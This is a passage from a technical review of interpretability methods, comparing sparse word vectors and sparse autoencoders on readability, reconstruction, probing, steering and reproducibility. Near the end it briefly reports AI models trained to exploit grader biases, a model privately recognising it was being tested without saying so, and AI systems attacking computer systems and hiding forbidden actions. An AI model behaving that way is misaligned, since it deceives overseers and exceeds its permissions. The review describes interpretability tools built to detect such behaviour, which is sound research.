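|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | highest variance | 3, averaged | 500–3,000 | 57 | 71 | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues | random | Mechanical Turk, majority | 1,000 | 23–26 | 28–42 | 68–75 |
| Templeton | random | Mechanical Turk | 3,000 | 31 | 77 | – |
| Gupta and Rao | random | 3 | 1,030–1,390 | – | 22–34 | 24–33 |

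The choice of dimensions is one possible cause. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors, which for GloVe is less than 1 percent of the 3,000, and those may be easier to interpret than the rest. The score for the original vectors also dropped, from 57 percent to about 25 percent, which suggests that the 2015 test was easier or its judges were more careful.

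But Templeton also used random dimensions and Mechanical Turk workers, and SPOWV scored 77 percent, so neither change alone can explain its low score in 2017. Templeton did restrict the tests to common lowercase words, which should make them easier, but the original vectors still scored only 31 percent under the same restriction.

The settings are a more likely cause. Subramanian and colleagues tuned SPINE for coherence, but for SPOWV they kept the settings that Faruqui and colleagues had recommended, except that they cut the vector length from 3,000 to 1,000 to match SPINE. They also describe SPOWV as a method without negative weights, whereas the 2015 intrusion test used the version that allows them, so the two studies may have tested different versions. No study has tested the effects of length, tuning and version separately.

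SPINE may still be the more readable method at 1,000 dimensions. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods at that length on vectors from medical papers, with both tuned for coherence. The researchers couldn't find enough judges with medical knowledge, so they compared each dimension with 93 groups of terms from a medical dictionary. For a group of $n$ words, they took the dimension's top words, up to a fixed multiple of $n$, and calculated what percentage of the group was among them. A dimension's score is its highest percentage for any group, at either end of the dimension.

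Averaged over all dimensions, SPINE scored 18.1 with GloVe and 16.7 with word2vec. SPOWV scored 9.9 and 12.3, and the original vectors scored 8.6 and 9.6. This measure avoids the problem with arbitrary signs, but it gives clear, narrow dimensions a low score. For example, a dimension for diabetes drugs would contain only a small part of a group for all drugs.

*Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) also ranked SPINE above SPOWV, using the same kind of distance ratio that Yamagiwa and colleagues used for ICA. SPINE scored 1.25 and 1.28, while SPOWV scored 1.12 and 1.08. A score of 1 means that the intruder doesn't stand out. SPINE's lead is much smaller on this measure than in the 2017 human test.

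Gupta and Rao found that SPINE did better on news and SPOWV did better on the other two collections. All the scores were close to what guessing would give, so the tests could hardly have distinguished a good method from a bad one. One question used the words "hyundai", "crumbled", "spectra", "suzuki" and "kia", and is easy only for someone who knows that the Spectra is a car.

The evidence suggests that sparse dimensions are usually easier to read than the original ones, but SPINE's large lead over SPOWV depends on how SPOWV is set up. The three original studies also left out rotated vectors, which were more readable than sparse ones in tests by Park, Bak and Oh.

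### Do longer vectors explain the better task scores?

SPOWV's vectors for GloVe are ten times as long as the originals, so a classifier has ten times as many numbers to work with. Faruqui and colleagues tried several lengths and found that average performance rose until the vectors were ten times as long, then began to fall. They also tried two simple ways of making vectors sparse without lengthening them, but neither improved performance. One replaces positive values with 1 and all others with 0, and the other keeps only the signs of large values. The resulting vectors averaged 69.0 and 69.8 over the tasks, compared with 71.0 for the original vectors and 75.2 for SPOWV's.

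Length alone can't help much either. The classifiers in that study represented a text by the average of its word vectors, $x$, and computed a weighted sum of its entries, $w'x$. If we use any matrix $M$ to stretch $x$ to 3,000 numbers, the new score is

$$w'(Mx) = (M'w)'x$$

which is just another weighted sum of the original entries. The extra numbers are useful only if they come from a nonlinear step, such as choosing a few directions for each word. SPINE's results point the same way, because its performance fell when it had 2,000 or more units.

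As a control, Templeton multiplied the sparse vectors by their dictionary to turn them back into dense vectors with 300 dimensions, which can't contain any information that the sparse vectors lack.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Sparse | Turned back into dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 85.4 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| Type of question | 84.2 | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| Word analogies | 88 | 50 | 83 |

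The sparse vectors did better than the original ones on both classification tasks, even though some information had been lost. They did much worse on analogies, such as finding "queen" from "king", "man" and "woman". Performance on analogies mostly recovered when Templeton converted the sparse vectors back to dense ones, so the information was still there, but the cosines between sparse vectors no longer reflected it.

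The two fruit dimensions of "pear" show how this can happen. "Pear" has 0.84 on the singular dimension and 0.25 on the plural one. If "pears" has the same values swapped, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.8, the cosine of the two words is 0.94 in the dense space. The cosine of their sparse vectors is only 0.55, because it's calculated as if the two dimensions were unrelated. A classifier can learn to give both dimensions the same weight, but cosine similarity is a fixed formula with no weights to learn.

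This fits the results on word similarity, where SPINE scored below the original vectors in both of its 2017 tests. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) repeated the comparison with ten training runs on two collections of text. On the larger one, the British National Corpus, word2vec's correlations with human judgements on three tests were 0.72, 0.65 and 0.57, while SPINE's were 0.66, 0.57 and 0.54. On the smaller collection, the gap reached 0.12. A method called SINr, which builds a network of words that occur together and makes each cluster a dimension, lost less than SPINE on most of the tests and took far less computing time.

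Making word vectors sparse and readable may not have to reduce performance. In *Word2Sense*, Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya (2019) used a method related to latent Dirichlet allocation to make sparse, non-negative vectors with a dimension for each fine-grained word sense. They reported results competitive with the best methods on word similarity.

None of the three original studies compared its sparse vectors with vectors of the same length and number of zeros made using random directions followed by a nonlinear step. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain in classification comes from finding meaningful directions. In the medical study by Samadi and colleagues, SPOWV's gain over the original vectors was only 0.9 points with either set.

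### Separating the senses of a word

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that sparse sums can partly separate the meanings that a single word vector mixes together. They start from a model of how text arises, in which a hidden vector $c$ stands for what the text is about at any moment and drifts slowly. The probability of a word $w$ is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$, so words whose vectors point the same way as $c$ are likely. Under this model, they proved that the vector of a word with two senses is approximately

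$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2}\, v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1 + f_2}\, v_2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of times the two senses occur, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vectors they would have if they were separate words. If nine in ten uses of "tie" concern sport, the sense for clothing contributes only a tenth.

To test this, Arora and colleagues picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the text, and trained a vector for it. With 10 such pairs, the GloVe vector of the invented word had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted mixture. With 30,000 pairs, which affected about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

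A vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways, so knowing that it is a mixture isn't enough to find its parts. Arora and colleagues therefore made all words share the same set of directions. The clothing sense of "tie", for example, should use the same direction as "shoe" and "jacket". They looked for about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, that could approximate each 300-dimensional word vector as a weighted sum of at most five. This method limits the number of non-zero weights directly, whereas the three earlier ones penalise their sum.

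The nearest words to the five atoms for "tie" include "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "scoreline" and "goalless"; "wires" and "cables"; and "operatic" and "soprano". The last atom looks like a mistake. Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two often are. Allowing more than five atoms per word mostly added noise, because the extra weights were small. About 100 of the 2,000 atoms had no clear meaning.

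Most of the weights were positive, although the method didn't require it. Arora and colleagues suggest that the subjects a word appears in explain its use better than the subjects it doesn't appear in. If so, banning negative values, as NNSE and SPINE do, matches a pattern already in the data.

They also devised a test that people can take. The test-taker sees a word with several meanings and a list of 20 senses, each described by eight related words, and picks the senses that belong to the word. The rest belong to other words. For "bat", the right answers include the animal, the sports equipment and the blink of an eye. When the method picked four senses, 65 percent of its picks were right, and it found 75 percent of the true senses. Random picks would score about 18 and 20 percent, respectively. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well as the method.

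Starting from NNSE vectors instead lowered the two results by 25 and 28 percentage points. That comparison used 300 dimensions, where NNSE vectors are most readable but perform well below their best. Rare senses remain a problem for any of these vectors because they make up only a small share of the mixture. The 2,000 atoms are also too coarse to give each sense its own direction, since English has far more word senses than that.

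## What do sparse autoencoders give up, and do they beat simpler methods?

Making word vectors sparse helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and SPINE's results fell when its vectors became too long. Researchers call this a tradeoff between readability and performance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can reduce performance in three ways. An SAE reconstructs activations inexactly. The language model predicts text less well when these reconstructions replace the original activations. SAE features may also work less well than a simpler method on a task such as detecting harmful requests.

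### What the copy leaves out

The usual measure of the copy's quality is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{E\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{E\,\lVert x - E[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for an SAE that copies activations perfectly and 0 for one that always returns the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. With about 160 features active per token, its explained variance was 0.85. Variance is measured in squared distances, so the missing 15 percent means that the typical error is √0.15 ≈ 0.39 times as long as an activation's typical distance from the average.

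To measure the damage to predictions, researchers run the language model with the copy in place of the activation and see how much its loss rises. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a score called loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

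$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's copy replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace it. If these are 2.0, 2.13 and 12.0, the score is 98.7 percent, which looks excellent only because zeros raise the loss so much.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested measuring the damage by how much training it would undo. He estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a model predicting as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022, shows why a small rise in loss can match such a large cut in computing power. It splits the loss into a floor of about 1.69, which no amount of training removes, and an excess that shrinks by a factor of about 1.42 with each tenfold increase in computing power.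 A model with a loss of 2.0 has an excess of 0.31. With a tenth of the computing power, the excess would be 0.44 and the loss 2.13, the same as with the SAE in the example. With a hundredth, the loss would be 2.32, which still gives a score of 96.8 percent.

Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's study of SAEs for GPT-4, replied that the comparison with zeros "gives misleadingly big numbers". With his team's largest SAE inserted, which had 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted about as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much computing power. Neel Nanda objected that converting loss into computing power is imprecise because the right scaling curve is hard to find. He prefers to report the change in loss itself.

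Reading neurons directly avoids relying on a reconstructed copy of the activations, but ignoring the weakest neurons still raises the model's loss. Tigges and colleagues measured a 2.9 percent rise. For a model with a loss of 2.0 on the curve above, that would be like training with about a third of the computing power.

How much the drop in prediction quality matters depends on how researchers use the SAEs. To explain a whole computation in terms of features, they have to insert SAEs at several layers, and the errors can add up. If they only read off which features are active, they leave the model's own activations in place, so its predictions don't change.

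### Good copies from the wrong directions

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all directions were equally common, three of them explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, which sets the number of active features for a whole batch, found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The TopK SAE, which sets the number for each activation separately, found 99.9 percent.

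In a more realistic version, the most common direction was active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the directions. The other three found 7 to 9 percent, and nearly all the directions those three found were common ones. The most common 8 percent of directions account for about 55 percent of all activity in this set-up, so they matter more than their number suggests. But someone looking for a rare kind of misbehaviour would want the directions that the SAEs missed.

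Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be even harder than their test, because real features are correlated. But their test is harder in one respect, because its artificial features interfere with each other much more. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues used partly random SAEs as a control, just as Heap and colleagues had used random language models. They tested the two from their test of explanation scores and a third whose dictionary directions stay completely fixed. In the table below, the explained variance is for one SAE design (JumpReLU), and the other two rows are for another (BatchTopK).

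| | Fully trained | Dictionary near random start | Dictionary fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but this overstates how well the baselines reconstruct. They explain 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for trained SAEs, which means 40 percent more squared error. The fully fixed versions do much worse.

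The concept test chooses the feature that best separates labelled examples, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing would score 0.50. The test uses only the encoder's output, so a random dictionary hardly affects the score. With the encoder held fixed, the score is 0.65, the same as Karvonen and colleagues got from that layer using the activation's own coordinates. Training adds only about 0.05.

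In the editing test, researchers try to change the model's output so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. They train a mask that selects which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The mask can combine many features, so it may be able to build a direction for country even if no single feature represents country. This would explain why SAEs with nearly random dictionaries do so well on the test, and it makes the test weak evidence that single features are meaningful.

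### Does a better copy predict better results?

Most developers have compared SAE designs by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether designs that do well on this measure also do well on others. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and ran eight kinds of test on them. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 active at a time.

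The designs often ranked differently on reconstruction than on other measures. In the Matryoshka design, the first part of the dictionary must produce a rough copy of the input by itself, and later parts add detail. Its copies were worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK, but with 40 to 200 active features it did best on five of the eight measures. The original ReLU design had the worst loss recovered, but with more than 200 active features it was the best at identifying a concept from a single feature.

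One reason for the disagreement is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with S and another for snakes. Both should be active on "snake", but the SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the S feature's direction to the snake feature's direction and leaving the S feature off. The reconstruction is just as good, but the S feature now has an exception that a reader wouldn't expect. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and higher explanation scores but also more absorption, although absorption increased only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

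An SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own direction. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature but explain nothing, much like word vectors in which every word has its own dimension. Chang and colleagues had similarly found that the topic model with the best predictions didn't have the most readable topics.

The rankings also depend on the language model. The Matryoshka design was better at removing an unwanted association, such as gender from a classifier of professions, but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this smaller model represents such concepts too weakly for the test to work. They recommend 50 to 150 active features as a compromise, since no single number was best for every task.

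### SAE features against ordinary probes

*SAEBench* mainly compares SAEs with each other. The obvious alternative for detecting a known concept is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries fitted to labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with simpler baselines on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two answers. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

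One study tested whether adding SAE probes to five other methods would help a researcher. For each task, the method that did best on validation data was then scored on new examples by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average AUC on new examples.

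Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, because a probe that chooses among a few meaningful features should have less room to pick up accidental patterns. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, sets in which one answer was rary, and sets with up to half the labels wrong. They also tested probes on texts that differed from the training examples. SAE probes gave no average advantage in any of these conditions. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French.

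In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes. Their SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in a text, and their baseline used the highest value of each coordinate in the residual stream. That baseline is poor because single coordinates have no special meaning. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest feature values, the SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent against ordinary probes that saw only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes learned how to weigh all the tokens.

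Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025, on the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it did clearly worse on the new kinds of request. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's copies of the activations also did clearly worse on them. The copies must have lost information that the task required, which links two of the three things that SAEs give up. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

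### An earlier advantage that came from tuning

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that researchers should put as much effort into improving baselines as into improving SAEs. Earlier research on word vectors shows why. In 2014, Marco Baroni, Georgiana Dinu and Germán Kruszewski found that vectors learned by prediction, such as word2vec's, were much better than older vectors based on counts. A year later, Omer Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Ido Dagan showed in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that much of the difference came from settings, not from the methods themselves.

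Word2vec includes several choices that its users may hardly notice. For example, when it draws random words for comparison, it raises each word's frequency to the power of 0.75. Levy and colleagues made the same change to the context probabilities in positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI):

$$P_{0.75}(c) = \frac{n_c^{0.75}}{\sum_{c'} n_{c'}^{0.75}}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of times context $c$ occurs. If one context occurs 10,000 times and another occurs once, their probabilities now differ by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. The rare context's probability is higher, so its PPMI values fall. This corrects PPMI's known tendency to exaggerate the importance of rare contexts.

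They transferred other settings in the same way and tuned four methods on the same text: PPMI tables, PPMI tables compressed with singular value decomposition, word2vec and GloVe. Most of the remaining differences on word similarity and analogy tasks were small, and no method was best overall. On some tasks, choosing good settings helped more than training on much more text.

The change from 19.6 to 8.7 percent in the probing study is a smaller example of the same effect. But an SAE that loses a comparison may also have had poor settings, and the debate about steering depends on whether this happened.

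### Steering with features

To steer with an SAE, a researcher sets one feature to a chosen strength $\alpha$ and makes the model continue with the changed activation. A common method also adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to copy:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so its error doesn't affect the result. The result is the original activation plus a multiple of one direction. Many simpler steering methods also add a multiple of one direction, but they find the direction in other ways.

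In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such directions with prompting and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. They used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and sampled 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary ones. The simplest baseline, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation for the ordinary responses from the average for the responses with the concept.

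A language model gave the steered text three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is also 0, so strong steering gets no credit if it ruins the text.

Prompting was the best method for steering the model, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did worse than difference-in-means. SAEs were also worse at detecting concepts, where difference-in-means was among the best methods. The detection test included deliberately difficult examples that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

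Part of the gap may come from the SAE's labels rather than its directions. The concepts were taken from SAE descriptions, which seems to favour SAEs because each concept should have a feature. But the descriptions were generated automatically, and if one is wrong, the SAE steers towards something else and scores badly. Difference-in-means isn't affected because it learns from examples written to fit the description.

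Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active mostly on posts with a given tag. Their score for a match between feature and tag is

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

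$TP$ counts the tagged posts that the feature detects, $FN$ the tagged posts it misses, and $FP$ its false alarms. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is 0.001. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, $c$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. The researchers then removed features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature, from 20 levels.

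With these changes, SAEs scored nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage because chat models learn to follow instructions. That advantage matters when judging how good the directions are, but someone who only wants a text about baseball will still use a prompt.

The result shows that SAEs contain some very good steering directions, but not that a typical feature steers well. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random. The new method also needs labelled data, so it gives up one of the main advantages of an SAE.

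### The case for unknown concepts

All these tests start with a concept that someone has already named. A probe for harmful requests needs examples of them, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels and might reveal something that nobody thought to look for. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues defended SAEs on these grounds in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

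Some of the best evidence comes from their own work on text data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) trained SAEs on vectors for whole texts and selected features that predicted an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline. A language model then described those features. On real data, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods that relied on language models, and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power. These findings are about texts and readers, though, and don't show how a language model works.

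Kantamneni and colleagues also found an SAE feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known set of sentences that people had judged for grammar. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote contradicted 25 percent of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the single feature matched the vote more often than either an SAE probe with 128 features or ordinary logistic regression. The vote isn't a perfect standard, because language models may make the same mistakes about grammar. When CoLA's creators had people check the labels, the disagreement was only 13 percent.

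The other pattern was in a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about style.

In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could have made the same discovery with logistic regression. For the ChatGPT texts, they ran the logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE still had two advantages. Its features already had public descriptions, and it could separate several patterns that a classifier combines into one direction.

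An experiment at Anthropic came closer to how SAEs are meant to be used in safety research. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of the system that graded it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, and some of their members used SAEs. But they could also search the training data, while the unsuccessful team could only talk to the model, so SAEs alone don't explain the difference.

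The defence also applies only to comparisons with methods that need labels. Independent component analysis doesn't need them, nor does reading the model's own neurons, as Cammarata proposes. To show that SAEs are especially good at discovery, researchers would have to ask people to look for an unknown problem in the same model using each method, and count how often they find it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer competitor that uses text instead of sparse features. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the method, like a sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release,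 the method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

In an automated test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with this tool beat the baselines. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

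### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority after its results on harmful requests. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on them with experiments, rather than aim mainly to reverse-engineer whole models. In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one of his influences was Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

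In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson still called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new version, the turn-averaged SAE.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also announced new priorities. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking". Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less.

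Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is showing more promise. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

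## Do the same features come back when training is repeated?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random directions, so two runs on the same activations produce different dictionaries. If a feature appears in only one of them, a researcher who builds a steering method or a safety check on it may be relying on an accident of the random start. Repeating the run can reveal such accidents, but whether a feature counts as having come back depends on how the researcher compares the two dictionaries.

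### Matching two dictionaries

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run need not correspond to feature 12 in the next. Researchers therefore compare every feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other, and treat two as the same if their cosine reaches a threshold, 0.7 in most studies. Random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so matches almost never happen by chance. But a cosine of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees, at which only half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

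There are two common ways to choose the pairs. Best match compares each feature with the closest feature in the other run. One-to-one assignment gives every feature a different partner and makes the sum of the cosines as large as possible, using a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose one run has features A and B, the other has P and Q, and these are the cosines:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
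| A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Best match pairs both A and B with P, so both count as found again. One-to-one assignment pairs A with P and B with Q, because that gives a total of 1.35 and the other pairing gives 1.10. B then fails the threshold. The choice hardly matters in practice, since *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) both tried the two methods and got nearly the same result with each.

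Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that also compares encoder directions. They match features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions.

The result can depend heavily on how strict the matching rule is. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of data. Between a run on 50 million tokens and one on 500 million, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 83 percent of features, but only 29 percent also passed the 0.7 threshold. With 5 million tokens, the figures were 67 and 2 percent. Features paired by both matchings can still be unrelated. In one such pair, the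 feature from the small run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

Even these figures may make the method look more consistent than it is. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same feature number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random values. Paulo and Belrose point out a similar problem with Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2, which all started from one random seed (the number that fixes the random starting values). An earlier finding that features correspond between neighbouring layers may be partly due to that shared seed.

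Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, avoid the threshold by averaging the cosines of the one-to-one pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two runs, $n$ is the number of features, and $\pi$ assigns each feature a different partner. The measure comes from research on independent component analysis (ICA). A value of 0.8 could mean that all pairs have a cosine of 0.8, or that four fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated, so it can't be compared with a percentage of shared features.

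### Repeated runs before sparse autoencoders

Comparing single axes of dense word vectors would make no sense, because a rotation changes every axis without changing the fit. In 2018, Laura Wendlandt, Jonathan Kummerfeld and Rada Mihalcea used a less demanding test that rotation doesn't affect. They defined a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours that two sets of vectors share, so a word with six neighbours in common is 60 percent stable. Even by this measure, words that occurred 100 to 200 times in the text were often unstable.

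Maria Antoniak and David Mimno reported in the same year that small changes to the collection of documents can substantially change which words are close together, especially when the collection is small. They advised researchers to average such comparisons over several sets of vectors, each trained on a random sample of the documents, and never to rely on a single set. In both studies, the vectors themselves had changed, not just their axes.

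Topic models also depend on a random start, and the order of their topics is arbitrary. In *Probabilistic Topic Models* (2007), Steyvers and Griffiths wrote that one advantage of topic models over latent semantic analysis is that a person can interpret each topic by itself. They also matched topics from different runs and found that many came back but some did not.

Users of ICA had a tool for this check by 2003. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *Icasso*, noted that most ICA algorithms give different components when run again, whereas principal component analysis gives a unique result. They distinguished two causes. The algorithm may stop at different solutions, some of them equally good because real data never fit the ICA model exactly. And a limited sample leaves statistical error even if the algorithm works perfectly. Icasso probes the first by changing the starting values and the second by resampling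 the data. It then groups similar components from all the runs into clusters. If $\sigma_{ij}$ is the absolute correlation between two components, $C$ a cluster and $\bar{C}$ everything outside it, the quality of the cluster is

$$I_q = \frac{1}{|C|^2}\sum_{i,j \in C}\sigma_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|\,|\bar{C}|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in \bar{C}}\sigma_{ij}$$

A cluster whose members have an average correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.05 with the rest scores 0.90. The index can be too high for a component that appears in only one run. Such a component can form a cluster by itself, and because its correlation with itself is 1, it would score 0.95 if its average correlation with the rest were also 0.05. Icasso also plots the clusters, so a user can notice a lone point.

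Himberg and Hyvärinen tried the tool on two minutes of magnetic recordings from a person's brain, with 15 runs of 20 components each. The seven most reliable clusters included signals from eye movements, the heartbeat, biting and a digital watch. The fourth most reliable had no known explanation, so a component can return in every run even when no one can say what it is.

Twenty years later, *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (Li, Matsuda and Yanaka, 2024) applied Icasso to word vectors. The researchers ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words in each of three languages and sorted the components into 300 clusters per language. The quality index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. By this standard, between a fifth and two fifths of the axes are reproducible, though the true share may be lower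 if some of these clusters contain only one component.

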